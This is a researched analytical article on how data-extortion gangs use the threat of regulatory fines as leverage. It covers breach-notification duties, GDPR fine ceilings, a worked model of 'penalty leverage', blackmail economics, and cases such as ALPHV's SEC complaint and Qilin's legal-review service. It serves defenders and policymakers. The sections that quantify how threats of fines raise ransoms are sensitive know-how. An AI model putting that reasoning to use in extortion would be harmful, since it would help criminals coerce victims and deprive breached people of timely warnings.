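# Regulatory penalties as leverage in AI-assisted data extortion

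## Breach notices, fines and data extortion

Data extortion is the crime of demanding money in return for not publishing or selling stolen data, or not reporting the breach. Some gangs also lock the computers of the organisation they attack (the victim), while others only steal data. Privacy law is meant to protect the customers, patients and staff whose records are stolen (the people affected), partly by punishing the victim. Gangs can therefore use the threat of penalties to press the victim for payment.

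*READ THIS ONE FIRST*, an entry in Ransomware.live's public archive of ransom notes, reproduces a text file that the criminal group Interlock leaves on victims' servers. Interlock writes that it has encrypted the company's files and copied its sensitive data, and that it will publish the data unless the company makes contact within 72 hours. It adds that a company that doesn't respond risks violating the GDPR (the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation), HIPAA (the American health privacy law) and four others, which cover American financial firms, Californian consumers, New York's financial sector and the United Kingdom. The company can then expect "massive fines, lawsuits, and irreparable harm to your reputation". This is probably a form letter, since hardly any company is subject to all six, and it names no sum.

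Some gangs have begun to put a figure on the fines a victim could face. In Insurance Business' *Ransomware gangs are using AI to fake your clients' legal exposure*, Alexandra O'Hare of the law firm Kennedys says that in one of the new reports gangs produce with AI, the attacker cited fines based on the worst possible reading of the stolen data.

Interlock's account of the law is self-serving. A company breaks the GDPR by protecting data badly before an attack or staying silent afterwards, not by ignoring a criminal. Breach notification laws require an organisation to tell regulators, the people affected or the public about a data breach.

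### From locked systems to stolen files

This kind of extortion grew out of ransomware, software that encrypts an organisation's files so that attackers can sell the key needed to read them. A victim with good backups can restore its files without buying the key. Gangs responded by copying the files before encrypting them, which gave them a second way to demand payment. CISA (2025), the US government's cybersecurity agency, describes Interlock as using this method, which it calls double extortion.

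Other groups dropped encryption altogether. GuidePoint Security, in *Ransomware and Cyber Threat Insights* (2026), attributes the change largely to logistics. Attackers who encrypt data have to build and maintain tools, manage keys and risk detection, and a victim with a decent backup can still restore the data, whereas theft requires only a way in and a way to get the data out.

In early 2021, the gang Cl0p exploited an unpatched flaw in Accellion's file-transfer software, copied data from more than a hundred organisations and sent each a demand. Coveware estimates in *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* that close to 25% paid. Coveware negotiates with extortionists for victims and bases these estimates on its own cases. When Cl0p did the same through the GoAnywhere software in March 2023, close to 20% of 100 to 150 organisations paid. A few months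 later it attacked between 2,000 and 3,000 organisations through MOVEit, and about 2.5% paid. Coveware recorded no payments in the 2024 campaign against users of Cleo's software.

Coveware reads this as a business in steady decline, but its own figures are slightly better for Cl0p than that. A 2.5% payment rate across 2,000 to 3,000 organisations gives 50 to 75 payers, which is probably at least as many as Accellion and GoAnywhere produced together. A gang that can steal from thousands of organisations at once can keep operating with a very low payment rate, at least for a while.

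Victims' responses did change, however, between 2021 and 2025. In 2021, by Coveware's account, victims often could not tell what had been stolen, regulators were still adapting to the notification rules, and many organisations thought that paying would solve the problem. In 2025 Cl0p stole sensitive files through Oracle's business software, and most victims again could not work out what had been taken. That would have been ideal for the attacker in 2021, but Cl0p got one of the weakest responses of any of its campaigns. Coveware credits better advice, in particular that paying does not remove the duty to notify.

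Encryption remains common. Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) reports that attackers succeeded in encrypting data in 56% of attacks, up from 50% a year earlier. Coveware has predicted a return to encryption, since a victim whose systems are down has a stronger reason to pay.

### How many victims pay, and how many there are

The payment rate, the share of extorted victims that pay, was 20% among Coveware's cases at the end of 2025. Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026), from the software company that owns Coveware, reports 23% in the first quarter of 2026 and 19% in the second, the lowest on record. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) reports a slight rise from July to September, with nearly 80% of cases ending without payment. These changes are small compared with the long-term fall in Veeam's annual averages, from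 about 77% in 2019 to 24% in 2025.

About 25% of victims of data theft without encryption paid the attackers at the end of 2025, more than the overall rate, but only 15% did two quarters later. These figures come from one firm's caseload and vary too much to support fine distinctions.

Estimates of how many victims pay depend on which victims are counted. Veeam warns that its cases are not a representative sample, and negotiators try to talk the victims who hire them out of paying. Sophos, which surveys organisations, found that 48% of those whose data the attackers had encrypted paid. Chainalysis, which analyses cryptocurrency payments, puts the rate at 28.8% for 2025, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. Just under 21% of GuidePoint's own negotiating clients paid in the third quarter of 2026, against 50% a year before, but Hinton (2026) points out in *Fewer Ransomware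 Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* that the 2026 figure represents about six clients out of 29.

GuidePoint also says that stolen engineering files put victims under less regulatory pressure to pay than customers' personal data does. It offers this to explain why it has confirmed no payments from Cl0p's latest campaign, which took mostly engineering files from about 71 named victims. By contrast, the gang ShinyHunters, which steals data without encrypting it, has averaged about $600,000 per tracked payment in 2026. GuidePoint's explanation is a reasonable guess, but the two gangs differ in many other ways. MOVEit also exposed the personal data of tens of millions of people, and hardly any of its victims paid.

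The payment rate has fallen, but the number of attacks has risen. Attacks are usually counted from leak sites, web pages where gangs name organisations to press them into paying. GuidePoint counted 2,279 victims on these sites in the second quarter of 2026, 43% more than a year earlier, and 2,760 in the third. Check Point, another security firm, counted 2,830 in the third quarter, the highest in its records, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay*.

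These are the criminals' own claims, and one gang padded its July list with what looked like old cases. Gangs also tend to remove victims that pay, so the lists grow when a smaller share of victims pay, even if the number of attacks stays the same. That effect is small, though, because a drop in the payment rate from 23% to 20% adds about 4% to the number of non-payers, while GuidePoint's count rose 75% over the same year.

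Official figures support the same conclusion with less certainty. Organisations reported 1,371 cyber incidents to the UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, between July and September 2026, a quarterly record (Martin, 2026, *Record number of cyber incidents reported to UK privacy regulator*). Reports that the regulator labels as ransomware fell from 1,253 in 2023 to 620 in 2025. However, it files most of the new incidents under "other", and it is unclear whether it counts theft without encryption as ransomware. The regulator opened formal investigations into 18 of the 1,371 incidents.

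### Whom the victim must tell, and by when

After a breach, a large company may face several reporting duties at once, each with its own audience and deadline.

| Law | Whom the victim must tell | By when | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The privacy regulator; also the people affected, if the risk to them is high | Regulator: 72 hours where feasible. People affected: without undue delay | Becoming aware of the breach |
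| HIPAA (US health privacy law) | The people affected and the federal health department; local media too, if the breach affects more than 500 residents of one state | Without unreasonable delay and within 60 days; the department accepts yearly reports of breaches affecting fewer than 500 people | Discovery, or the day on which reasonable diligence would have led to it |
| US state laws (all 50 states have one) | Affected residents; in many states the attorney general as well | Varies: some states set a fixed limit, often 30 to 60 days, and others require notice without unreasonable delay | Usually discovering or confirming the breach |
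| SEC rule for companies listed in the US | Investors, through a public filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission | Four business days | The company's own decision that the incident is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor |

Under Article 33 of the GDPR, reprinted in GDPR.eu's *Notification of a personal data breach to the supervisory authority*, a victim need not tell the regulator about a breach that is unlikely to put anyone's rights or freedoms at risk. It must still keep an internal record, as the lawyer Thomas Helbing explains in *Personal Data Breach (Data Breach)*. American health law reaches smaller organisations than people tend to expect. When Interlock claimed a dental research company as a victim, Daily Security Review's *InterLock Claims Park Dental Research in 24-Hour Healthcare Blitz* pointed to the 60-day notification duty as the likely consequence.

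The 72-hour deadline starts when the victim becomes "aware" of the breach. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, treats a victim as aware once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. Under the board's guidelines, a victim that receives a ransom note may check its systems first, and is considered aware once the check confirms the attack. A criminal's claim therefore does not start the 72 hours, but it does oblige the victim to investigate.

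Lawyers at Kennedys warn that a victim that believes an exaggerated claim may notify on the basis of facts that later prove wrong, while one that dismisses a true claim as a bluff may miss the deadline. Insurance Business also advises waiting to notify until the victim's own investigation has caught up. Taken literally, that advice is dangerous, because the deadline passes long before most investigations finish. Article 33 lets the victim report what it knows within 72 hours and send the rest in phases, so an incomplete early report is normal and correcting it later is acceptable.

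Under the SEC rule, by contrast, the deadline runs from the company's own judgment about the incident. The company must make that judgment without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident, but what counts as unreasonable is open to some argument.

New York's financial regulator already requires serious incidents to be reported within 72 hours, and as of January 2026 CISA was planning the same limit for 16 critical infrastructure sectors, according to Covington's *Ransomware in 2026* (2026). The European Commission, by contrast, has proposed giving victims longer. Interlock's 72-hour deadline is the same length as the GDPR's, so whether or not the gang intended that, a European victim has to make decisions about paying and about reporting in the same three days.

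### The GDPR's two fine ceilings

A statutory maximum is the largest fine the law allows. Data Breach Cost's *GDPR breach fines* lists two under the GDPR. The lower is €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, and the upper is €20 million or 4%, whichever amount is higher in each case.

Failing to notify, or notifying late or incompletely, falls under the lower ceiling. So does a breach of Article 32, which requires security appropriate to the risk. The upper ceiling covers breaches of the basic principles of data protection, people's rights over their data, and the rules on transferring data out of the EU. Those principles include keeping personal data secure, so the same weak password policy can fall under either ceiling, depending on which article the regulator invokes. Regulators sometimes invoke both, as the UK's did against British Airways in 2020.

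Maximum fines are largest relative to sales for small firms, because the fixed sums exceed the percentages below €500 million in turnover. A firm that sells €50 million a year faces a theoretical maximum of €20 million, or 40% of its annual sales, while a firm that sells €2 billion faces €80 million, or 4%. An extortionist can accurately quote the €20 million figure to frighten a mid-sized company. Actual fines are usually a small fraction of the maximum, but a frightened board may not know this in the first days after an attack.

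### Four kinds of loss

Besides any fine, the people affected by a breach may sue the victim, and customers may leave. The victim also has to pay for investigators, lawyers, notification letters and rebuilt systems. Sophos puts the average cost of recovery at $1.7 million per incident, more than four times the median ransom that Coveware's clients paid in the third quarter of 2026.

Executives often treat these losses as one. Veeam reports that victims still bring up two casino companies that attackers hit within days of each other in 2023. One reportedly paid $15 million, while the other refused and lost an estimated $100 million over ten days of downtime. The comparison is a weak argument for paying in a data-only extortion, because the downtime comes from encryption, and a victim whose data was only copied can keep trading.

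The advisers disagree about whether paying prevents lawsuits. Covington, a law firm, notes that some American courts let people sue once their data appears on the dark web, because publication counts as concrete harm. If a payment prevents publication, it might prevent the lawsuit. In Coveware's experience, paying does not meaningfully reduce the likelihood of litigation. Both could be right, since Covington is describing a legal defence and Coveware is describing what tends to happen, including cases where thieves leak the data after being paid.

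Loss of customers is the harm that depends least on the facts. Lawyers at Kennedys warn that a gang can do damage with invented documents, because the public sees the leak before anyone can check it.

Regulatory penalties are linked to the other costs of a breach. A breach notice can alert the people affected to a possible legal claim and prompt customers to leave. Claimants can use a regulator's published finding of poor security as evidence. Under the GDPR, a regulator must also weigh what the breached company did to limit the harm, so spending on the response can reduce the fine. These links make it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company paid its extortionists to avoid a fine or to head off a class action.

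## How much of a penalty a ransom payment could avoid

A threat of fines is worth money to an attacker only if paying the ransom would make the fines smaller or less likely. If the victim will owe the same fine whatever it does, the attacker has nothing to sell, however large the fine is. Penalty leverage is the difference that payment makes:

penalty leverage = expected penalty if the victim refuses − expected penalty if it pays

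An expected penalty is the likely size of a penalty multiplied by the chance that a regulator imposes it. Penalty leverage is the victim's expected penalty if it refuses to pay the ransom minus its expected penalty if it pays. Penalties for the payment itself, such as a fine for sending money to a group under sanctions, raise the second amount and so reduce the leverage. Lawsuits, lost customers and downtime are not counted, so a victim may have other reasons to pay even when its penalty leverage is zero.

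A possible fine can give an attacker leverage in three ways. Paying the ransom may let the victim hide the breach. It may also stop the attacker from publishing the files, and publication could increase the fine. Finally, the victim may be wrong about the fine, in which case the leverage is only perceived but can still raise the ransom.

### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, a firm has lost customer records through weak security. If it refuses to pay the ransom, it reports the breach and expects a fine of €1.0m. If it pays and stays silent, the regulator has a 30% chance of finding out anyway, perhaps from an employee or a customer, and would then impose the same fine plus a €1.5m penalty for concealment. The expected penalty for paying and hiding the breach is therefore 30% of €2.5m, or €0.75m, which is €0.25m less than the fine for reporting it.

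The firm could also refuse to pay and not report the breach, but the attacker would then publish the files. If that raised the chance of discovery to 90%, staying silent would cost an expected €2.25m, more than twice as much as reporting.

Small changes to the example move the result a long way. The amounts below are in millions of euros.

| Case | Expected penalty if the firm refuses | Expected penalty if it pays | Leverage |
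|---|---|---|---|
| The firm pays and stays silent | 1.0 | 0.3 × (1.0 + 1.5) = 0.75 | +0.25 |
| The firm pays but still reports | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| The concealment penalty is 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 × (1.0 + 3.0) = 1.2 | −0.2 |
| The regulator halves the fine for firms that report | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| The firm believes a worst-case fine of 8.0 | 8.0 | 0.3 × (8.0 + 1.5) = 2.85 | +5.15 (perceived) |
| Publication raises the fine to 1.3, and the firm pays and reports | 1.3 | 1.0 | +0.3, if the attacker keeps its word |

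When the firm hides the breach, the attacker's leverage is 70% of the ordinary fine minus 30% of the concealment penalty. Doubling the ordinary fine to €2.0m would therefore raise the leverage from €0.25m to €0.95m if the concealment penalty stayed the same. Legislators who raise fines for poor security without also raising the expected penalty for hiding a breach increase attackers' leverage.

The leverage depends just as much on the chance that a hidden breach is discovered, falling from €0.75m at a 10% chance to zero at 40%. That chance is hard to measure because nobody can count the breaches that stay hidden.

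A negative figure means that hiding the breach costs more than it saves. The firm can still pay the ransom and report the breach, which brings the leverage back to zero and makes the attacker's legal threat worthless. A discount on the fine for firms that report has the same effect. In the example, any discount that brings the reporting firm's fine below €0.75m is enough. This matches a condition that Angelucci and Han derive for employees who confess to corporate crime, that the sanction for reporting should be lower than the expected sanction for silence.

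In the €8m case, the attacker's exaggeration adds leverage only if the victim also thinks that paying will make the fine go away. A firm that believes in the €8m fine but intends to report whatever happens expects to be fined €8m either way, so the perceived leverage is zero. Interlock's ransom note encourages the mistaken belief that payment prevents the fine by presenting legal trouble as a result of not responding. A firm that took this literally would expect no penalty after paying, so the perceived leverage would be the whole fine.

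An attacker's only real leverage over a firm that reports honestly is the threat to publish the files. A regulator may impose a larger fine if the files are published, because the people affected suffer more harm. The €0.3m figure holds only if the attacker never leaks the files after payment. If half of paid attackers leaked them anyway, it would be €0.15m.

### Late reports, unclear duties and unrelated crimes

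Once a victim has told the regulator about the breach, the attacker loses the leverage that came from hiding it. The attacker can still threaten to publish, which in the example is worth at most €0.3m. Many victims have to tell several authorities, however, and need to do the calculation separately for each. A company that has told its European regulator but not the American states could still hide the breach from the states, although one public notice makes it much more likely that the other authorities will find out.

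The attacker's leverage grows if the victim misses the reporting deadline. Suppose the regulator adds €0.5m for a late report. The firm's expected penalty is now €1.5m if it comes forward and still €0.75m if it stays silent, so the attacker's leverage has tripled to €0.75m. A firm that spends the first three days negotiating instead of reporting therefore gives the attacker more leverage.

Doubt about whether the law requires a report also helps the attacker. Suppose the firm's lawyers think there is a 50% chance that it must report. Staying silent breaks the rule only if the duty exists, so the expected concealment penalty falls to €0.75m. Paying and hiding the breach then costs an expected 0.3 × (1.0 + 0.75), or about €0.53m, and the leverage rises to about €0.48m. This assumes that a firm that refuses to pay reports the breach despite the doubt, as a cautious firm probably would.

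An attacker who reads a victim's accounts may also find an offence unrelated to the breach, such as tax evasion. Suppose the penalty would be €2.0m, and the tax authority has a 5% chance of discovering the offence alone but an 80% chance if the attacker sends it the files. The expected penalty is €1.6m if the victim refuses to pay the ransom and €0.1m if it pays, so the leverage is €1.5m, six times that of the original example. Reporting the breach wouldn't reduce this figure, because a breach notice wouldn't reveal the tax evasion, and paying might keep the offence hidden.

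The definition should count this as penalty leverage, since payment lowers the expected penalty. But the leverage doesn't come from breach notification law, so reforming that law can't remove it. The firm can remove it by going to the tax authority first.

### Blackmail as private law enforcement

The tax case is ordinary blackmail, and economists and lawyers have argued for fifty years about why blackmail is a crime. *The Private Enforcement of Law*, a 1974 working paper by Landes and Posner, described the blackmailer as a kind of private police officer. An offender will pay up to the cost of the punishment to keep the offence secret. The offender then loses roughly as much as after a conviction, but the money goes to the blackmailer instead of the state.

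Landes and Posner still thought there were good reasons to ban blackmail. Legislators set high fines partly because the state catches few offenders, and high fines let it spend less on policing. A private enforcer who keeps the fine will hunt harder when fines are high, which leads to too much enforcement. Alternatively, the blackmailer settles for less than the fine, and the offender is punished less than the legislature intended.

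Both problems show up in data extortion, but the first is worse here than in their model. The gang exploits the weak security it discovers, so more "enforcement" means more thefts. The original example shows the second problem. If the attacker captured the whole €0.25m of leverage, the firm would be as badly off as if it had reported. If the attacker captured less, carelessness would cost the firm slightly less.

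*Corruption and optimal law enforcement* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2001) models how an offender and the official who catches them split the gain when the official takes a bribe to stay quiet. The bribe equals the fine multiplied by the official's share of the bargaining power, so an official with 70% of the power gets $7,000 to overlook a $10,000 fine. For the firm in the example, the same split would add €175,000 to the ransom.

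Their model also covers officials who threaten to frame innocent people, a case directly relevant to careful firms. In their numerical example, offenders face an 11% chance of detection, and breaking the law costs an expected $1,100 without corruption. When officials are corrupt, offenders expect to pay $770 in bribes, while innocent people expect to pay $231 to avoid false accusations. Breaking the law then costs only $539 more than obeying it, so fewer people are deterred.

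Inflated claims about fines also weaken the incentive to protect data if they frighten well-run companies into paying, in addition to bringing in money for criminals. A company that spends money on security and still pays a ransom to avoid a fine has gained less from that spending.

Unlike a corrupt official, who can usually make a fine go away after taking a bribe because no one else knows about the offence, a gang can offer only its own silence. The duty to notify remains, which is why the €1.0m fine in the example gives the gang only €0.25m of leverage.

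The victim also can't be sure that the gang will stay silent. Polinsky and Shavell note that a restaurant inspector who takes a bribe could come back and demand another, and that an owner who expects this won't pay the first time. The inspector can solve the problem by handing over the evidence. But a victim can't check that a gang has given up every copy of a digital file, so the gang can offer only its reputation as assurance.

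*Blackmail* (Berman, 2011), a critical survey of the debate, describes a similar argument by the legal scholar Joseph Isenbergh. Isenbergh argues that if courts won't enforce a promise of silence, the buyer gains little control over the secret and so won't pay much. He adds that making blackmail a crime may strengthen the bargain, because a blackmailer who has exposed himself to prosecution has a reason to keep quiet. This reasoning applies to a neighbour with compromising photographs, but hardly to an anonymous gang abroad, which has already committed serious crimes and risks little more by breaking its word.

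Other economists object to blackmail because it wastes effort. In *Blackmail* (written in 1979, published in 1993), Ginsburg and Shechtman imagine someone who spends $200 on research to uncover a secret and then collects $300 for keeping it. Society gains nothing from the $200 of work, which goes into "digging up dirt, at real resource cost, and then reburying it". Yerokhin points out in *The Social Cost of Blackmail* (2011) that this argument doesn't cover a blackmailer who learned the secret without effort. A gang that stole the files to sell or publish gets the evidence of poor security with almost no extra work, so the waste lies mostly in the theft.

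Ginsburg and Shechtman also argue that, spite aside, a blackmailer gains nothing by carrying out a threat unless he expects to threaten other people later. Extortion gangs clearly expect to, and publishing one victim's files makes their next threat more believable. Sending the files to a regulator could do the same.

In Overcoming Bias' *Blackmail Enforces Law*, the economist Robin Hanson instead proposes legalising blackmail as an especially cheap and flexible way to enforce the law. If his argument were applied to privacy law, ransoms would act as fines for bad security, at no cost to the taxpayer. Berman's survey shows that the case against legalising blackmail is weaker than most people assume. When Richard Posner returned to the subject in 1993, he found the economic arguments inconclusive where the blackmailer threatens to reveal an undetected crime.

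But this debate mostly ignores another purpose of privacy law, which is to warn people whose data has been stolen. A breach notice lets them know to change their passwords, watch their bank accounts or expect fraudulent calls. When a firm pays for silence, they don't get that warning, even if the ransom punishes the firm by exactly the right amount.

Gangs also choose victims who are likely to pay, and these aren't necessarily the most careless ones. Regulators can be far more selective, and the UK regulator formally investigates only a tiny fraction of the incidents reported to it. Landes and Posner defend this sort of restraint because it lets a public agency ignore cases that the law covers but that do little harm, which a gang has no reason to do.

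Berman's explanation of why blackmail is wrong applies to gangs that claim to be defending privacy. Deciding whether to reveal someone's secret takes careful thought about the harm it will do, and a person who has thought it through will normally act on their conclusion. Someone willing to drop the matter for money probably never believed disclosure was justified. A gang that cared about the customers in the stolen files would warn them whether or not the company paid.

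Under Berman's definitions, extortion is a threat to do something forbidden, such as publishing stolen customer records, while blackmail is a forbidden threat to do something that is otherwise allowed. A gang's threat to tell a regulator the truth about a company's security generally fits the second definition, because the disclosure itself is usually legal. One ransom note can contain both threats, but only blackmail raises the puzzle that theorists have debated.

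### Game models of the decision to pay

*On the Economics of Ransomware* (Laszka, Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) uses game theory to model ransomware, with each side picking its best move given what the other is likely to do. Organisations first decide how much to spend on backups while the attacker chooses how hard to attack and how much to demand. A victim then pays if the ransom is no higher than its loss from permanently losing data divided by its backup effort. If the loss would be €2m and the backup effort is 4, the victim pays up to €0.5m.

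The victim in this model also loses money while its systems are down, but it loses the same amount whether or not it pays the ransom. Downtime therefore doesn't affect the decision to pay, just as an unavoidable fine adds no leverage.

The model contains no fines. Adding €0.25m of penalty leverage raises the most that the victim would pay from €0.5m to €0.75m. If the victim makes ten times the backup effort, the original €0.5m falls to €0.05m, but the €0.25m doesn't change. Laszka and colleagues say that backups wouldn't deter attackers who steal data.

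*Dynamics of targeted ransomware negotiation* (Ryan, Fokker and colleagues, 2021) focuses on the attacker's uncertainty about how much the data is worth to the victim. The attacker can improve its estimate by putting effort into examining the victim's private documents. It then makes a demand, the victim makes a counteroffer, and the attacker accepts or walks away. The lower the counteroffer relative to the demand, the more likely the attacker is to walk away. With a moderately aggressive attacker, an offer of half the demand fails half the time.

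In this model, a deal benefits the victim only if the price is below the value of the data multiplied by the chance that the decryption key works. The value of a promise of silence needs a similar discount for the chance that the attacker breaks it. But while a victim learns within hours that a key is faulty, it may not learn of a broken promise until months later, when it is too late to report on time.

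An attacker probably finds penalty leverage harder to estimate than the value of the data. Stolen files may show the firm's turnover, which laws cover it and what its auditors said about its security. They rarely show how likely the regulator is to find out about the breach, or what the directors believe about fines. Yerokhin finds that a blackmailer who is the only seller of a secret, and must guess its worth to the buyer, demands more than is best for society.

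*Ransomware Negotiation* (2025) extends the bargaining to several rounds of offers, with an attacker who knows neither the data's value nor how much the victim can afford. After payment, the attacker chooses whether to release or delete the data. This fits a locked system well, but a victim whose files have only been copied wants the attacker to delete the copies.

In *Winning the Ransomware Lottery*, Galinkin (2021) calculates an attacker's expected profit as the chance of payment multiplied by the amount paid, minus the cost of the attack, which Galinkin put at about $4,200. At an average payment of about $170,000, one of the figures Galinkin used, raising the payment rate by one percentage point adds about $1,700 per victim. A legal threat that costs less than that to write for each victim would be profitable if it persuaded one more victim in a hundred to pay. These figures are five years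 old, but the reasoning still holds.

All of these models assume that the victim calculates correctly. Sharma (2024), in *Taming the Ransomware Threats*, instead uses prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people make risky choices. People feel losses more strongly than gains, judge outcomes against a reference point, and give too much weight to small probabilities. An attacker can exploit these tendencies by describing total ruin to make the ransom look cheap. A 1% chance of a €20m fine has an expected cost of €0.2m, but a director who treats it as a 10% chance will act as though it were €2m.

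Sharma proposes a scoring formula for deciding whether to pay, but it shouldn't be used. A high score means that the firm should pay, yet the formula gives firms with recent backups a higher score, even though backups reduce the need to pay. Sharma also lists legal risk as a factor victims should consider but leaves it out of the formula.

None of these calculations includes a fine, so none includes a regulator that can change its behaviour. A regulator that raises the concealment penalty or rewards early reports changes the victim's best move, and an attacker who understands this will change the demand. The models also treat the victim as one person spending their own money. In a real company, the shareholders bear the fine, while the executive who decides whether to pay may lose their job once the breach becomes public. That executive may have a strong personal reason to buy silence even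 when the penalty gives the attacker no leverage over the company.

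## Attackers who threaten to report their victims

The attacker in the worked example knew the law and could expose the firm at will. Real attackers have invoked regulators since at least 2019, often with a poor grasp of the law, and they have done so in three ways. Some, like Interlock, only cite a fine the victim could face. Others offer to keep the breach from the regulator in exchange for less than the fine. A few send the regulator an attacker-filed report, meaning a complaint or tip about their victim.

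Observers who don't separate these acts have called the tactic new more than once. Security Affairs called it a novelty in 2020. Flashpoint's *The Emergence of Ransomed* (2023) described threats of privacy fines as never observed before. Nine days later, KELA's *GDPR Gambit* (2023) listed gangs that had made such threats for years.

### Citing the fine

In December 2019 the ransomware gang REvil wrote on a Russian hacker forum that companies unwilling to pay it could "pay x10 more to the government", according to Akamai's *Ransomware Report 2025* (2025). KELA attributes almost the same line to the ransom notes of another gang, SunCrypt, so one probably copied the other.

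If the firm in the worked example paid the €0.1m ransom and hid the breach, it would save an expected €0.15m, because it would still risk discovery. The €0.9m saving implied by the slogan would require the ransom to replace the fine.

The gang Grief paraphrased Article 33 of the GDPR. This was an odd choice, because Article 33 requires victims to report the breach whether or not they pay.

By 2023 gangs were tailoring some of these threats to the victim. NoEscape told a British technology company that it must already know the consequences of a leak, since it had hosted a webinar on the GDPR in 2018. Cloak, a newer group with about half its listed victims in Europe, mentioned the GDPR in its standard ransom note. KELA found no evidence at the time that gangs made much use of other countries' privacy laws.

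### Selling silence

The 2020 attacks on MongoDB, a widely used database program, are the earliest large case of attackers threatening to report their victims. An unknown attacker used automated scripts to find databases left online without a password and put a ransom note in each one. ZDNet broke the story (WeLiveSecurity, 2020), based on findings by Victor Gevers, a Dutch researcher who looks for insecure databases.

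Ducklin reproduces the note in *MongoDB ransom threats step up from blackmail to full-on wiping*. The attacker demanded 0.015 bitcoin within 48 hours and threatened otherwise to leak the data and "contact the General Data Protection Regulation", saying the owner would face "a heavy fine or arrest". SiliconANGLE's *Ransomware targeting MongoDB databases threatens to report victims for GDPR breach* (2020) put the demand at $137 and the number of databases at 22,900, nearly half of those exposed at the time. If every owner had paid, the attacker would have made about $3.1 million.

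The attacker clearly didn't know the law well. The GDPR is a law, so no one can report a victim to it, and it provides for fines, not arrests. To carry out the threat, the attacker would also have had to work out who owned each of the 22,900 databases and which country's regulator was responsible. That was a lot of work for $137 each, so the threat was mostly a bluff.

The accusation was accurate, though. Leaving a database of customer records without a password is a clear security failure, and the owner would have had little defence. Security Affairs suggests that the attacker kept the ransom low so that paying would look better than risking a penalty. It's impossible to say whether this worked, partly because the attacker also began wiping the databases, so an owner who paid may have just wanted the data back.

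Ransomed, which appeared in August 2023, built its brand around the same offer. Its operators launched it as a hacking forum, relaunched it within days as a blog that named victims, and called themselves the "Leading Company in Digital Peace Tax". They demanded between €50,000 and €200,000. Flashpoint thinks they deliberately set these sums below the likely fine. It notes that the largest GDPR fine had exceeded €1 billion, though that doesn't indicate what a typical victim would owe.

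Most of Ransomed's claims are doubtful. Flashpoint found little evidence that the attacks had happened. The Record's *Pay our ransom instead of a GDPR fine* names three supposed victims (a private club in Washington, the credit agency TransUnion and the insurer State Farm) and notes that none had reported a recent breach. All three are American, and the GDPR would apply to a club in Washington only in unusual circumstances.

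Some gangs threaten to report matters other than the breach. Sophos' *Turning the screws* describes a post in which the gang Monti claimed that an employee of its victim had searched for child sexual abuse material. Monti said it would give the evidence to the authorities if the company didn't pay. If the claim was true, Monti was offering to conceal a crime against children for money. As in the tax case in the worked example, a prompt breach notice doesn't remove this kind of threat.

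### Filing the report

In November 2023 the gang ALPHV, also known as BlackCat, reported a victim to the SEC, the American securities regulator. The gang said it had broken into MeridianLink, an American company that sells lending software to banks and credit unions, and it demanded payment for not publishing the stolen data. On 15 November it posted screenshots of the complaint. SecurityWeek believes this was the first time a ransomware group had filed one against a victim.

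ALPHV's complaint, which Debevoise's *Hackers Turned Whistleblowers* (2023) quotes, accused MeridianLink of failing to disclose a significant breach within the four business days set by the SEC's new rule. But companies didn't yet have to comply. The SEC's final rule (2023) took effect on 5 September but gave companies until 18 December to begin reporting incidents, and smaller ones until June 2024. ThreatDown also missed this delay, giving 5 September as the start of the duty in *Ransomware gang files SEC complaint about victim*.

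The complaint would have been weak even in January. The four days start when the company decides an incident is material, and Baker McKenzie points out that nobody outside knew whether MeridianLink had done so. The company told The Record that it had found no evidence of access to its production systems and that the disruption was minimal (*MeridianLink confirms cyberattack after ransomware gang claims to report company to SEC*, 2023). In 2024 it told investors that no cyberattack had had a material impact on its business.

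ALPHV is unlikely to have wanted the SEC's whistleblower reward. The law firm Debevoise explains that an award requires an enforcement action with penalties above $1 million, and that the claimant must be a named person. The firm thinks the gang filed its complaint to pressure MeridianLink and future victims, since an SEC investigation is expensive for a company even before any fine.

### Reporting as a service

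Many gangs rent their software to other criminals, called affiliates, who carry out the attacks and share the ransom. Some of these gangs have made regulatory threats part of the service. RansomHub, which appeared in early 2024, instructed its affiliates to report victims to privacy regulators, and Akamai lists European, Chinese and Saudi laws among those RansomHub invoked. Another gang, WereWolves, claimed to put stolen files through a "criminal legal assessment". Sophos also found an advertisement on a criminal forum seeking someone to look for violations and suspicious spending, though it couldn't tell whether a ransomware gang had placed the ad.

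In June 2025 the administrator of Qilin, then the most active ransomware gang, announced a "call lawyer" button for affiliates. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2025) says the service reviews the stolen data, assesses which laws the victim may have broken and prepares documents for tax agencies, law enforcement or regulators. Check Point suspects that Qilin relies on AI for many of its new services. Arete, an incident response firm, says only that Qilin portrays the people who answer as an internal legal team, so they may not be lawyers.

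An affiliate can use such a service to cite a fine more convincingly, to price an offer of silence or to draft an actual complaint. Security Affairs says the service is meant to intimidate companies and inflate the potential damages during negotiations, which suggests that Qilin mainly wants better threats. Check Point Research attributes the near doubling of Qilin's victim count in the second quarter of 2025, from about 35 a month to nearly 70, to affiliates who moved over when RansomHub shut down. The legal service came at the end of that quarter.

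Krebs on Security (2026) reported in February that Scattered Lapsus ShinyHunters, an English-speaking extortion gang, notifies journalists and regulators about the extent of a theft while it is still demanding money. The gang also floods companies with email, threatens executives' families and makes fake emergency calls that send armed police to their homes.

Some of its victims reportedly pay, perhaps as much to end the harassment as to keep the data from spreading, so it is very hard to attribute any of the payments to the regulator's involvement. Allison Nixon of the security firm Unit 221B, whom the gang has repeatedly threatened, argues that negotiating brings more harassment and that companies should refuse.

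### When the threat to report is credible

Filing a report takes an attacker very little effort, since it requires only an online form. Jim Doggett of the security company Semperis told The Record that ALPHV was risking unwanted attention from American police by filing one. That risk is real, but ALPHV had also attacked MGM Resorts, which surely drew more police attention than the report did.

The larger drawback for attackers is that once they report a victim, they can no longer demand payment for not reporting it. After ALPHV filed its complaint with the SEC, MeridianLink could pay only to keep its data off the leak site, so any gain from filing had to come from future victims.

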